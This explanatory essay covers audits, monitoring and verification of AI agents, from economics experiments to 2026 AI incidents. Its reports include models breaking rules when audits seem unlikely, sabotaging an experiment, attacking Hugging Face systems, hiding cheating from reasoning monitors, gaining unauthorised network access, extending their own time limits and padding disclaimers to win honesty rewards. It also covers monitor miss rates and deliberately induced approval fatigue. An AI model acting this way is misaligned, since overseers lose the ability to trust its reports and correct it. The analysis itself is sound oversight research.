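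Random audits also save money where a fixed rule would work. The lender in Townsend's model audits every report of a bad result, but auditing a random share is enough if the risk of being caught makes lying unprofitable. If that share is one in four, the lender saves three quarters of the auditing cost.

A reward for passing an audit can further reduce the necessary audit probability. If the group pays the provider a reward *R* whenever an audit finds nothing wrong, the provider risks losing that reward by misusing its access, so *R* is added to *g* and *F* in the formula. A reward of 600 dollars lowers the necessary probability from 25 to about 16 per cent. An honest provider would expect to receive about 94 dollars a month in rewards, which the group could deduct from the regular fee. Economic models of taxation support a similar conclusion that, under quite general conditions, the authority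 should audit some returns at random and reward the taxpayers it finds truthful.

When a principal cannot audit every agent, the choice of whom to audit interacts with how much each agent receives. Brzustowski and Erlanson (2024), in *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity*, study a principal who divides a resource among several agents, each of whom wants as much as possible and privately knows how much it ought to have. The best scheme combines random audits of certain reports with deliberate departures from the ideal division. If ten laboratories applied for shares of one computing budget, the funder would accept giving some of them the wrong amount so that laboratories gained less by exaggerating their needs.

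### What happened when people expected audits

Olken (2007, *Monitoring Corruption*) tested whether the prospect of an audit deters corruption in road building, using 608 Indonesian villages. Each village had received about 8,800 dollars, most of which usually went on surfacing a dirt road. The normal chance of a government audit was 4 per cent. After the villages were awarded the money but before building began, officials in a randomly chosen group of them learned that an audit was certain. The auditors would read their findings aloud at a public village meeting.

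Olken measured theft independently of the auditors. Engineers dug ten holes in each finished road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained, and surveyors asked about local prices and wages. The team also built four short roads to see how much material is normally lost in honest construction. It then compared its estimate of each road's cost with what the village claimed to have spent. The share of spending that was missing was 27.7 per cent in villages with the usual 4 per cent chance of an audit and 19.2 per cent in villages certain to be audited.

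That 8.5-point difference just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.058). It shrinks to 4.8 points in one version of the analysis, which effectively discards part of the sample. When smaller structures such as culverts and retaining walls are included, the effect is about 9 points in every version and clearly significant. There is good evidence that the reduction is real, but its exact size is less certain.

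The timing shows that the threat of an audit changed behaviour. The final audits took place after the engineers had measured the roads, so they could not have affected what the engineers found. Some villages were also audited during construction, and they did no better than the rest. J-PAL, a research network that runs field experiments on poverty, reports in its summary *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia* that each audit cost 500 dollars and left the village 245 dollars better off after all costs.

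Still, almost a fifth of the money went missing although everybody knew an audit was coming. In the formula, *a* was 1 and misuse still paid, so *d* or *F* must have been too low. The auditors reported problems in 90 per cent of villages, but these were mostly procedural, such as a missing receipt or a tender nobody had put in writing. Such problems are suspicious but don't prove theft, and prosecutions were rare. In audited villages where the head faced re-election within two years, and so had more to lose from a bad report, missing spending fell to about 6 per cent. Officials also gave more jobs to their relatives, which the auditors did not check. Similarly, if an audit covered only an AI agent's choice of sellers, the agent's provider might turn to something the audit didn't cover, such as buying larger quantities than the experiments need.

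The Indonesian experiment compared rare audits with certain ones, so it cannot show how well an audit rate of 25 per cent would have worked. Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002), in *Monitoring, Motivation and Management*, analysed an experiment in which an American company varied the rate more finely at its 16 call centres, where employees phoned people to ask for charitable donations. Employees earned a bonus for pledges, which tempted them to invent some. The company called back some of the supposed donors and deducted any pledge that the donor denied.

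At four centres, the company raised the true share of pledges it checked by call-back to 25 per cent but told employees about only some of the results, so it appeared to them to be checking 0, 2, 5 or 10 per cent. Neither the employees nor their supervisors knew about the experiment. The design separates the two uses of an audit, because the company learned from all the call-backs while employees could respond only to those they heard about.

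Some employees noticed quickly. Each suspicious pledge that went unreported in the first week was followed by about 1.3 more from the same employee in the second. Part of that link may only mean that people who invent pledges keep doing so, but an estimate over the whole experiment, based only on differences in assigned audit rates, still gave a rise of 0.7 to 0.8. Nagin and colleagues suggest that employees could have found out by comparing notes. By their rough calculation, somebody who invented four pledges a week under 10 per cent checking would escape all reports about a quarter of the time. Three such people would all escape only 1.6 per cent of the time, so if none of them had been reported, chance would be an unlikely explanation.

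Many employees did not take advantage. At the centre with no apparent checking, only 16 of the 39 employees surveyed made more suspicious calls in the second week. Even that overstates the response, because 9 of 27 also made more at the centre where the apparent rate stayed at 10 per cent. Employees with a good opinion of the company reacted about half as strongly as those with a poor one. Those who thought an equivalent job would be hard to find reacted more strongly, although the theory predicts that people with more to lose will be more careful. This was one company with high staff turnover, and the employees had chosen where to work, so the exact proportions may not hold elsewhere. But the same audit rate had different effects on different people, and a formula with a single *g* and *F* for everybody leaves that out.

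Oversight can also be too remote from the fault to have much effect. US federal agencies draw random samples of the previous year's payments and estimate how many were improper, meaning that the agency should not have paid or paid the wrong amount. This is sampling to learn on a very large scale, with improper payments estimated at 247 billion dollars for 2022. Ban and Hill (2025), in *Efficacy of Congressional Oversight*, asked whether agencies improve after Congress calls their officials to a hearing about improper payments. Their main estimate is that the improper share falls by about 0.1 percentage points a year for an agency and by 0.17 for an individual programme. This effect is small compared with the average programme's share of 5.9 per cent in 2021, and one of their alternative methods found no substantial effect.

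A hearing is a weaker incentive than an audit with a penalty, and many improper payments come from missing documents or poor information systems, which fear of a hearing cannot fix. Ban and Hill also found that the measured share of improper payments seemed to rise in the year of the hearing, though the estimate is uncertain. They think that agencies under scrutiny looked harder and found errors that were already there. A research group that starts auditing its agent should expect a similar rise in measured errors, and bad figures in the first month would not prove that the agent has got worse.

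### What carries over to AI agents

The sampling arithmetic applies fully to AI agents because it depends on how many faults there are and how the group draws the sample, not on why the faults occur. Correction may be easier than with people. When an audit shows that the agent buys too much memory, the group can change its instructions and run it again on the same orders to check the result. The main limitation is that fifty-nine clean checks are evidence only about the model and instructions that produced those purchases, so the group has to restart the count when the provider replaces the model.

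Whether the prospect of an audit deters violations is a separate question. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve language models act as a company's purchasing assistant. The models had to choose a seller of toner cartridges, and a regulation required the seller to have an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified seller charged 5,200 dollars, and the cheapest without a certificate charged 2,800. When the prompt stated the rule as a command and did not mention enforcement, ten models followed it every time, and the other two followed it in 96 and 83 per cent of cases.

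The researchers then added that enforcement was by random audit, that being flagged was unlikely, and that the fine was 2,400 dollars. Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100 to 34 per cent and Gemma 4's from 100 to 48. Five models still complied every time, and compliance in several others fell by amounts too small to mean much with 25 trials per condition. When the audit became likely and the fine rose to 7,200 dollars, Gemini 3 Flash returned to full compliance.

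The deterrence formula predicts this pattern. Breaking the rule saves 2,400 dollars, which the company keeps even if it has to pay the fine. A fine of 2,400 would deter only if detection were certain, and a fine of 7,200 would deter if the chance of detection were above one third. The formula does not explain why a model that obeyed when there was no fine would start calculating when told of a small one. Okamoto and colleagues compare this with a study of day-care centres, where parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they took it as a price. For models that react this way, Okamoto and colleagues advise leaving the size of the penalty out of the prompt. Announcing a low audit rate to such an agent may leave a principal worse off than saying nothing.

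The company would pay the fine, and the model treated it as a cost to the company, much like the price of toner, so the results don't show that these models fear fines. Other information in the prompt had effects at least as large. With weak enforcement and the rule stated as a neutral fact, Grok 4.1 Fast complied in 8 per cent of trials, but in 92 per cent when the prompt added that another company had been fined. Under the same conditions, an urgent deadline brought compliance down to 9 per cent or less in all twelve models. The prospect of an audit is one of several pieces of information that can change what an agent does.

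A punishment aimed at the agent itself can fail completely. In the simulated society of AI agents in *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), one agent, called Anchor, received 54 of the 57 sanctions in one study and carried on. Across all sanctioned agents, half of the next crimes came within an hour of game time. Anchor had been instructed in its profile to create conflict, and in its reasoning it treated being reported as more of the conflict it was seeking. One simulated agent with an unusual profile is weak evidence about purchasing software, but the case shows that *F* in the formula has to be something the agent itself is disposed to avoid. For a language model, that depends on its training and instructions.

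Training can stand in for deterrence, because a model penalised in training for the kinds of misuse that audits have uncovered may come to avoid them without anticipating any particular audit. But it may instead learn to avoid detection. *Truthgate* (2026) cites earlier work in which a monitor that read a coding model's reasoning caught 95 per cent of two kinds of cheating, against 60 per cent for a monitor that had only the model's actions and outputs. When the researchers trained the model too hard against the first monitor, it kept cheating but stopped revealing its intention in its reasoning. Developers who train on audit findings therefore need some audits whose results are never used in training.

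The prospect of an audit may also make behaviour worse, because an agent that expects an audit and can reach the record has a reason to interfere with it. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) builds a mathematical model of an incident in July 2026, when AI agents under evaluation attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents believed that somebody would scrutinise their transcripts, they could reach the infrastructure involved, and nobody detected them for days. In the model, the attack occurs only when all three conditions hold. The paper adds that agents which see others go unpunished would lower their estimate of the risk, so deterrence wears off unless they sometimes see detection happen. The call-centre employees drew the same inference from their missing reports.

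The research group mostly needs to deter the provider, and the 25 per cent calculated above is a reasonable starting point for a contract with it. The group should plan its audits of the agent itself as if they had no deterrent effect, and choose how many to run based on what it needs to learn.

### When the agent suspects a test

If an agent behaves better when it thinks it is being tested, overseers learn only about its best behaviour. Several studies from 2026 suggest that language models can often tell when they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six models as they read prompts from evaluations and from ordinary use. A simple statistical classifier could separate the two kinds of prompt in all six models, scoring above 0.7, where chance is 0.5. The models therefore carry some information about the difference, but this result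 doesn't establish that they act on it.

A model's written output is a poor guide to whether it suspects a test. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), leading models very rarely wrote that they might be in a test, and the paper treats that rate as a lower bound because a model can suspect a test without mentioning it. The rate also varies widely by model and scenario. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed models in a simulated AI laboratory that was about to run an experiment the model had reason to object to. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it suspected a test in 12 of 20 runs, while no model outside Google's Gemini family did so in more than 2 of 20.

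Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of the 12 runs where it mentioned a possible test and in 4 of the 8 where it did not. The difference means little with so few runs, and Lynch and colleagues could not rule out that the model also recognised the scenario in the runs where it did not say so. People usually worry that a model will behave better when it suspects a test, but it might also behave worse in an obvious simulation than it would with real money. In either case, the sabotage rate in these runs may differ from the rate in real use.

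If an agent behaves better when it recognises a check, an audit can be much less likely to find faults. Suppose the purchasing agent makes faulty purchases 5 per cent of the time in ordinary work but 1 per cent of the time when it recognises a check. If the group announces each of its 59 checks in advance, the chance of seeing at least one fault falls from 95 to 45 per cent. More announced checks would not solve the problem, because they would only give a more precise estimate of the 1 per cent rate, not the rate in ordinary work.

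The group can avoid most of this problem by choosing what to audit after the agent has acted. If it picks 47 of March's 120 purchases at random in April, the agent cannot have treated those 47 differently from the other 73, since nobody knew in March which they would be. The agent may know that audits take place and behave more carefully all month, but it would do so on every purchase, so the sample is still representative. The group can't learn from the sample how the agent would behave if the audits stopped. Choosing afterwards also requires records of all 120 purchases that the agent had no chance to alter.

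## What continuous transparency adds and what it spoils

The best reason for continuous transparency is that someone watching can stop the agent before it signs a bad contract, whereas a later audit cannot recover the 4,000 dollars. The drawbacks are harder to see. An agent that expects to be watched may decide differently, and the people watching can take in only so much.

### Stopping an action before it takes effect

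Live observation also helps with mistakes that start small. Suppose the group asks for lung scans, and the agent looks for X-rays when the researchers meant CT scans. It buys storage sized for X-rays, rents processors with too little memory for CT scans, and starts negotiating a $4,000 licence for X-ray images. The orders look consistent with one another, but a researcher who saw the first search could have corrected the agent in one sentence.

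*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) traces such failures to the gaps between what the user wants, what the agent plans and what it does. One of the paper's examples is The AI Scientist, a system Sakana AI introduced in 2024 to automate research. When its experiments ran past a time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster, as it should have. Someone who read only the finished results might never learn of this.

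Software can monitor an agent on the principal's behalf. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company extended its automated monitoring after its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Before these incidents, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests live, but it mostly ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts after the tests. It then added a classifier, a program that labels a model's actions acceptable or suspect as the model attempts them. If a model tries to break out of its test environment, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

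The block makes the person's reaction time much less important, because a slow answer just delays the action. If the monitor only sent an alert, an agent that can sign a contract in two seconds would have signed it long before anybody read the message.

Blocking software also makes mistakes. The newsletter Resilient Cyber reports error rates for another Anthropic classifier, which decides whether the coding agent Claude Code may act without asking its user. The classifier wrongly stopped 0.4 per cent of ordinary actions and let through 17 per cent of actions that overstepped the agent's instructions. If the same rates held for purchases, the research group's 121 monthly purchases would produce a false alarm about every two months, and about one overstepping purchase in six would go through. That might be acceptable for a 50-dollar order, but the group would still want a person to approve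 the contract first.

The person who receives an alert can also misjudge it. When Anthropic screened the tasks it uses to train its models, human reviewers dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have.

### Why an expert may decide worse when somebody watches

Even if live monitoring were free and somebody read all of its output, the principal could end up worse off, because the agent may change its decisions to suit the observer.

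Economists had some reason to think otherwise, because Holmström showed in 1979 that a principal who can tie pay to whatever it observes never loses by observing more. Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, considered agents who have no such contracts and want to be seen as capable, such as a fund manager who wants clients to stay.

In a version of Prat's numerical example, a research group employs a human buyer to choose between a newer and an older data set, each equally likely to be the right one. Half of all buyers are able and half are poor, and neither the group nor the buyer knows which kind this buyer is. An able buyer always recognises the newer set when it is right, but can only guess when the older set is right. A poor buyer always guesses.

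Buyers who follow their own judgement choose correctly 75 per cent of the time when the newer set is right (the average of 100 and 50) and 50 per cent of the time when the older set is right, or 62.5 per cent overall. Their judgement is also evidence of their ability, since 60 per cent of those who privately favour the newer set are able, compared with 33 per cent of those who favour the older one.

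Now suppose the group sees which set the buyer chose and later learns which was right. If it assumes that buyers follow their judgement, it will estimate the chance that this buyer is able as follows:

| | Newer set was right | Older set was right |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer chose the newer set | 67% | 50% |
| Buyer chose the older set | 0% | 50% |

Choosing the newer set never gives the buyer a lower rating and sometimes gives a much higher one. A buyer who privately favours the older set has a two-thirds chance of being right, but choosing it gives an expected rating of 33 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for the newer set. The buyer therefore ignores the private judgement and chooses the newer set, as an able buyer would be expected to do.

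The group can work this out too, so it learns nothing from the choice. Decisions are now right only 50 per cent of the time, no better than tossing a coin, and the group's estimate of the buyer's ability stays at 50 per cent. Prat calls the first a loss of discipline and the second a loss of sorting.

If the group sees only whether the experiment worked, and not which data set the buyer chose, a success raises the buyer's rating to 60 per cent and a failure lowers it to 33 per cent. (Prat's manuscript gives 40 per cent for a failure, but the ratings would then not average the initial 50.) The buyer therefore does best by following the private judgement, which makes success most likely. The group gets the 62.5 per cent success rate and also learns something about the buyer.

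Seeing the choice does harm in this example because choosing the newer set is a much better sign of ability than choosing the older one. If an able buyer also recognised the older set at least three quarters of the time when it was right, buyers would follow their judgement even when watched. The group would then gain by watching, because it would learn more about the buyer's ability from seeing the choice. Prat proves that, in this model, watching either leaves decisions unchanged and improves what the principal learns, or makes both worse.

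But a promise not to look is hard to keep, because once the buyer has chosen, the group always gains by looking. Prat adds that the principal would benefit most from looking afterwards in the cases where it should have promised not to.

### Seeing actions and seeing consequences

Prat's result depends on whether the buyer expects the group to see the choice, so a complete archive that somebody always reads could distort decisions as much as a live screen. Checking only some of the choices can avoid this. With the numbers above, the buyer still follows the private judgement if the group has at most a two in seven (29 per cent) chance of looking up the choice. A random audit of one choice in four would stay within that limit, as long as the buyer cannot predict which ones will be audited.

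The limit depends on how often the group learns the result. If it learns only half the time which data set was right, the limit falls to about 15 per cent, because a buyer who follows the crowd is less likely to suffer for it. Prat proves that a principal who knows more about the consequences can safely see at least as much of the action, and concludes that nobody should reveal a decision before its results are known. Sweden follows a similar rule. Its freedom-of-information law, the oldest of any country, gives citizens no right to the papers behind a public decision until the authorities have carried it out.

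As evidence, Prat cites a comparison of American investment funds by Lakonishok and colleagues. Pension-fund managers, whose clients question them about their strategy, did worse than mutual-fund managers, whose clients mostly look at yearly returns. This fits the theory but supports it only weakly, because the two kinds of fund differ in other ways.

Fox and Van Weelden (2012), in *Costly transparency*, showed that seeing consequences can also do harm when some wrong decisions are worse than others. Prat's model treats them all as equally bad. Suppose a 4,000-dollar contract has an 80 per cent chance of being sound, and turning down a sound one costs the group 300 dollars in lost time. The expected loss is 800 dollars from signing and 240 from refusing, so the group would want the buyer to refuse. But a buyer who wants to be proved right will sign, because signing turns out to be right four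 times in five. If the group could not observe the outcome, the buyer would have less reason to choose the likelier answer.

Fox and Van Weelden also found that when one answer looks much more likely from the start, the principal should see either the action or its consequences, but not both. A research group that reviews results should therefore weigh each mistake by how much harm it did, because counting how often the buyer was right would encourage the wrong decisions.

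In *The Transparency Paradox*, Bernstein (2012) found a related effect in a large mobile-phone factory in China, where managers could see the production lines across an open floor. Observers who worked on the lines as ordinary employees discovered that workers had found better ways to do some tasks. The workers hid these methods when managers came near, because they would have had to explain why they were departing from the official procedure. Bernstein then put curtains around some of the lines as an experiment, and output on those lines rose by roughly 10 to 15 per cent.

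The workers were avoiding interference, while Prat's buyer is trying to look able, but in both cases people made less use of what they knew because somebody could see them use it. The factory still counted the finished phones, so the curtains did not hide consequences, and workers behind a curtain could still see one another. Some of the gain may have come from less distraction rather than more privacy, and this was one factory, so it would be rash to expect a 10 per cent gain elsewhere.

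### When training penalises what a model writes

An AI agent's provider has customers to keep, even though the agent itself has no career. If the provider knew that the research group watched every step, it might tune the agent to write long justifications and to choose well-known sellers even when a small seller had better data. Training can also change visible conduct more directly, because developers reward and penalise what a model produces.

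*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports what happened when a penalty for shortcuts (ways of scoring well without doing the task properly) was accidentally applied to the reasoning a model writes before answering. The figures come from a small training run that was not part of any production model. They appear in a passage of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

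Over the run, words associated with shortcuts appeared 61 per cent less often in the model's reasoning. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. But solutions with the typical features of a shortcut became 26 per cent more common, and the share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26 per cent, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number not mentioned rose from 11 to about 46. The penalty may not have caused the extra shortcuts, since a model can learn more of them as training goes on.

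Better evidence that the penalty caused the silence comes from a comparable run without the visible reasoning, in which the amount of discussion stayed roughly constant. The comparison is between two small runs, so the exact figures may not hold for larger ones, but the result fits the earlier finding, cited in *Truthgate*, that a model can learn to cheat without writing down its intention.

Training can also teach a model to address an audience. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after the model began writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even for tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model had also found that it could earn a reward meant for honesty by piling on disclaimers, so a principal who measured candour by the number of caveats would have rated it highly.

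The parallel with Prat is closest in the loss of information, which occurs in both cases because the principal gives the agent an incentive to change the evidence the principal wanted to use. When the group judges its buyer by the visible choice, the choice stops revealing what the buyer thinks. Similarly, a model's visible reasoning becomes a poorer guide to what the model does if training penalises that reasoning.

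The mechanism is different, though. Prat's buyer expects the group to look and works out how to appear to them. Google's model could change without any such expectation, because training made some kinds of text less likely. The observer also sees something different. Prat's principal watches the decision itself, which gets worse as a result. In Google's run, the penalty applied to what the model wrote about its decisions, and the clearest damage was to that account.

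Because of these differences, Prat's principal has to promise not to look, while a developer can read the reasoning as often as it likes, provided nothing it finds there affects the rewards in training. Google cites the run as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Such a policy can be broken by accident. Anthropic discovered that some of its training runs had used the model's reasoning because of faulty settings. When Anthropic added live monitoring to its training environments, it modified the classifier so that models would have no incentive to evade it.

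The research group does not train its agent, so reading the agent's reasoning will not by itself make that reasoning less reliable. But if many customers dropped a provider whenever its agent wrote something worrying, providers would have a reason to train their agents to write nothing worrying.

### How much a person can take in

Human observers have limited attention, which the discussion so far has left out. Magentic-One, a Microsoft system in which several AI agents work together, generated 90 messages totaling 7,230 words to answer one trivia question. Reading them would take about half an hour.

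Ordinary use also produces more text than most people can follow. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code. On average, each instruction led to about ten actions and 2,400 words of output, which takes about ten minutes to read. Users who appeared to be novices at their task got 5 actions and 600 words per instruction, while experts got 12 actions and 3,200 words. Experts, who are best able to judge the agent's work, therefore had about five times as much to read per instruction as novices did.

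Many agents ask for permission before they act, which is supposed to direct the user's attention to the actions that matter. This works badly if the agent asks too often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a reviewer who receives five requests with one who has already approved three hundred harmless ones. The second reviewer is more likely to approve a dangerous action, so the paper concludes that sending more actions to a person can make the system less safe.

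Suppose again that 4 per cent of the research group's purchases are useless. A staff member who approves only the contract, and catches 80 per cent of useless purchases, prevents an expected loss of 128 dollars. If the agent asks for approval of all 121 purchases, the staff member reviews 10,000 dollars of spending but may be so tired of requests that they catch only 10 per cent of the useless ones. The expected saving is then 40 dollars, for 121 times as many approvals. Approving everything prevents more loss only if the staff member still catches more than 32 per cent of useless purchases, without counting the extra time it takes.

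Attackers can also exploit a reviewer's fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the AI companies Perplexity and Anthropic both identify approval fatigue, in which people grow used to requests and stop examining them, as a core weakness. It adds that Google DeepMind expects attackers to cause this fatigue deliberately, or to show harmless-looking summaries to reviewers who trust the software too much. A dishonest seller could therefore try to hide one bad order among many trivial requests.

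The principal may not notice that review has stopped working. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for agents producing more than people can review, and warns that it can begin long before any particular failure gets past review.

### What users do with the choice

Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, but users can switch this off. Anthropic found that new users, with fewer than 50 sessions, let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 per cent of turns (the stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5 per cent for users with about 10 sessions.

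Resilient Cyber reports Anthropic's figure that users approve 93 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests. We can learn little from this figure alone about how carefully users read the requests. If 93 per cent of requests were harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 93 per cent of them, but so would someone who refused 7 per cent at random.

The two current explanations of these data are that people stop overseeing agents as they get tired and lose skill, and that people learn to oversee agents more efficiently.

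Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) make the first case in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They argue that people have to assess a flexible agent's actions while it works, because nobody can test in advance everything it might do, but that current systems make this assessment nearly impossible. The user has to pursue a goal, follow the agent's plan and judge the risk of each step while answering a stream of requests. Under that load, people fall back on rules of thumb. The paper cites research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests.

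Loss of skill takes longer to appear. Someone who used to compare data sets and now only approves the agent's comparison gets less practice at spotting a bad one. Bainbridge described a version of this in 1983 as an irony of automation. She observed that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is for the rare moment when it fails. Passi and Singh make the related point that an agent that is nearly always right can be harder to oversee than one that often fails, because its user relaxes.

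Mitchell and colleagues add that weak oversight could reinforce itself. If developers treat approvals as a sign of good work and train on them, an agent may learn to produce confident summaries that tired people approve quickly. Approvals would then become easier to get and, like the written reasoning in Google's run, less informative.

The evidence for this account is uneven. Approval fatigue is plausible, and the companies that make the agents acknowledge it. The evidence that overseeing agents erodes skill is more indirect. Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on users' own reports and on research into other tasks, including a study that found weaker connections between brain regions in people who wrote essays with a language model. Anthropic's data suggest that if oversight does erode expertise, people will be less able to rescue the work when something goes wrong. Among coding sessions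 that ran into trouble, 15 per cent of those led by experts still reached a success confirmed by hard evidence such as passing tests, against 4 per cent of those led by novices. But the comparison is between different people, so it cannot show whether anyone's expertise declined.

Anthropic prefers the second account, in which new users rarely need to interrupt because they approve each action, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Managers call this management by exception. Resilient Cyber reads the data the same way and argues that approving every action doesn't match how people work with autonomous systems.

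The rise in interruptions is the main evidence for this account, but it is weaker than it looks because users may interrupt for reasons unrelated to oversight. In Anthropic's sample, users interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32 per cent of cases, but in 17 per cent they did so because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others interrupted because they already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves.

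The number of interruptions per turn also depends on how long the turns are. In Anthropic's later study, the agent took 12 actions per instruction for experts and 5 for novices. If turn lengths differed in the same way between experienced and new users, experienced users' 9 interruptions per 100 turns would be 0.75 per 100 actions, and new users' 5 per 100 turns would be 1 per 100 actions, so experienced users would interrupt less often per action. This is only a possibility, because expertise at a task is different from experience with the product, but the per-turn figures don't rule it out. People who find the agent unreliable may also give up before their 750th session, which would leave a more trusting group.

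### What would tell the two accounts apart

The two accounts predict different patterns in the same records. If people are tiring, they should spend less time on each request as a session goes on, even when the requests become more complicated, and refuse less often even though the agent is no better. If they are managing by exception, they should pass over routine steps but slow down, ask questions and interrupt when the stakes rise, so their interruptions should cluster around real mistakes. To distinguish the two, Mitchell and colleagues propose measuring review time, refusals and requests for more information.

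Even these measures leave some doubt, because a short review may be careless or may come from an expert who sees at once that an order is fine. The most direct test, which Mitchell and colleagues also recommend, is to plant known errors in the agent's work and count how many the user catches, rather than infer the detection rate from approvals.

A fair test would randomly assign users either to approve every action or to let the agent run and interrupt it when necessary, with the same errors planted for both groups. It would include new and experienced users and place errors both early and late in a session. Each group being compared would need about 40 planted errors to distinguish a detection rate of 80 per cent from one of 50 per cent with reasonable confidence, and more if the same few people reviewed them all. If experienced users who let the agent run caught as many errors as those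 who approved every step, the second account would be largely right for that kind of work. To test for loss of skill, researchers would have to follow the same people for months and have them do some of the work without the agent.

The research group can run a small version of this test by occasionally adding a harmless fake order to the approval queue, such as one from a seller it has told the agent to avoid. A staff member who approves the fake probably needs fewer requests or a break from reviewing. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance and that managers may turn them into a performance target. Reviewers judged by review time can leave each request open for two minutes without reading it, and those judged by refusals can turn down good orders to look vigilant.

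## What verification on demand requires

Verification on demand requires a complete record that is protected against alteration, kept long enough, and searchable. It also requires a checker independent of the agent, a trigger that prompts the principal to look, and the power to correct what the check finds. The researcher who needed only ten minutes to find out whether a data set bought in March had arrived had all of these. Other people had already arranged for the bank and the sellers to send their records to an archive, had kept the agent out of it, and had deleted nothing by May. The researcher knew where to look, did not have to take the agent's word, had a reason to ask, and could have claimed missing files from the seller.

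A search that Anthropic made in July 2026 tested how many of these conditions it met. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Two days later, Anthropic began searching the stored traces of its own cybersecurity tests for similar incidents. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the search covered 141,006 test runs. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a faulty configuration had left the connection open, and neither Anthropic nor the firm that built the tests knew.

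Anthropic could establish in one day what had happened three months earlier only because it generally stores the traces of such tests. But the search missed an incident, and the company later withdrew part of what it had concluded from the traces it found.

### A record that is complete, unaltered and still there

If the record has gaps, a principal who finds nothing wrong in it cannot tell whether anything went wrong. The research group can look for gaps by comparing its archive with a count from another source. If the bank statement lists 121 payments and the archive holds papers for 118 purchases, three payments need explaining. The comparison would miss anything the agent obtained without paying, such as a free trial it signed up for in the group's name.

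Anthropic had a gap of this kind for eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers it uses to block conversations about biological weapons did not run on the platforms where people give feedback on its models. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the recording of flags. About 50,000 people produced 133 million exchanges on the platforms in that time. The list of flagged conversations would have included none from these platforms, whether or not anyone had misused the models.

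The raw conversations survived, so a late check was still possible. Anthropic had one of its models read everything people had written, and the model marked 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which testers deliberately try to misuse a model. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the exercises chosen at random, and found no clear misuse. Even so, the company concluded that the discovery made it more likely that similar unknown gaps existed. It also raised its February estimate of the risk from its models, which had not covered these platforms, from "very low" to "low".

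A complete record is of little use for verification if the agent can change it. Even an honest agent may delete the only copy of an invoice while clearing old files to free up storage. Records that the bank and the sellers send straight to the archive are safe from this because the agent cannot write to the archive.

The trace comes from the agent's own software, but a program can make later changes to it visible. The program computes a short code, called a hash, from each entry and the hash of the entry before it. If somebody alters the entry for the fortieth purchase, that entry no longer matches its hash. Correcting the hash breaks the match at the forty-first entry, and so on to the end. An agent with access to the whole archive could recompute every hash, so the group should keep a copy of the latest one outside the archive. The hashes can't show whether an entry was accurate when it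 was recorded. If the agent received 30,000 images but recorded 50,000, they would still match.

Records also have to be kept for longer than a problem takes to detect. A fourth incident at Anthropic took place in January 2026 and was discovered only in August. If the company had deleted traces after 90 days, the traces of that incident would have been gone by the start of May, and the search in July could not have covered anything before 24 April. The research group may likewise discover a fault in a data set only when somebody uses the data. If the group buys data in March for an experiment in November, it should keep the March records for at least eight months.

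A month's 240,000 words of trace take up less than two megabytes, so storage costs little. Privacy is a better reason to delete records, because traces can contain personal messages, passwords and other people's data. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) suggests setting the retention period by type of action and keeping selected records longer once a dispute begins.

### Finding the right records

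Anthropic had the trace of the January incident all along. To disclose the incidents quickly, it had relied on AI agents to search for the relevant traces, and they missed a set of tests that also had internet access. Anthropic explained in September that staff found the missing set in August while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator that was going to investigate the incidents. Staff then scanned the set and found the January incident, the fourth overall. More careful reading of the first 141,000 transcripts would not have uncovered it, because it was not among them.

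The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including other kinds of tests, training runs and the logs of subordinate agents. Software first looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and selected 9.2 million transcripts (about 2 per cent) for Claude to review. At ten minutes each, one person would need about 740 years of full-time work to read those, so at this scale another AI system has to do most of the reading.

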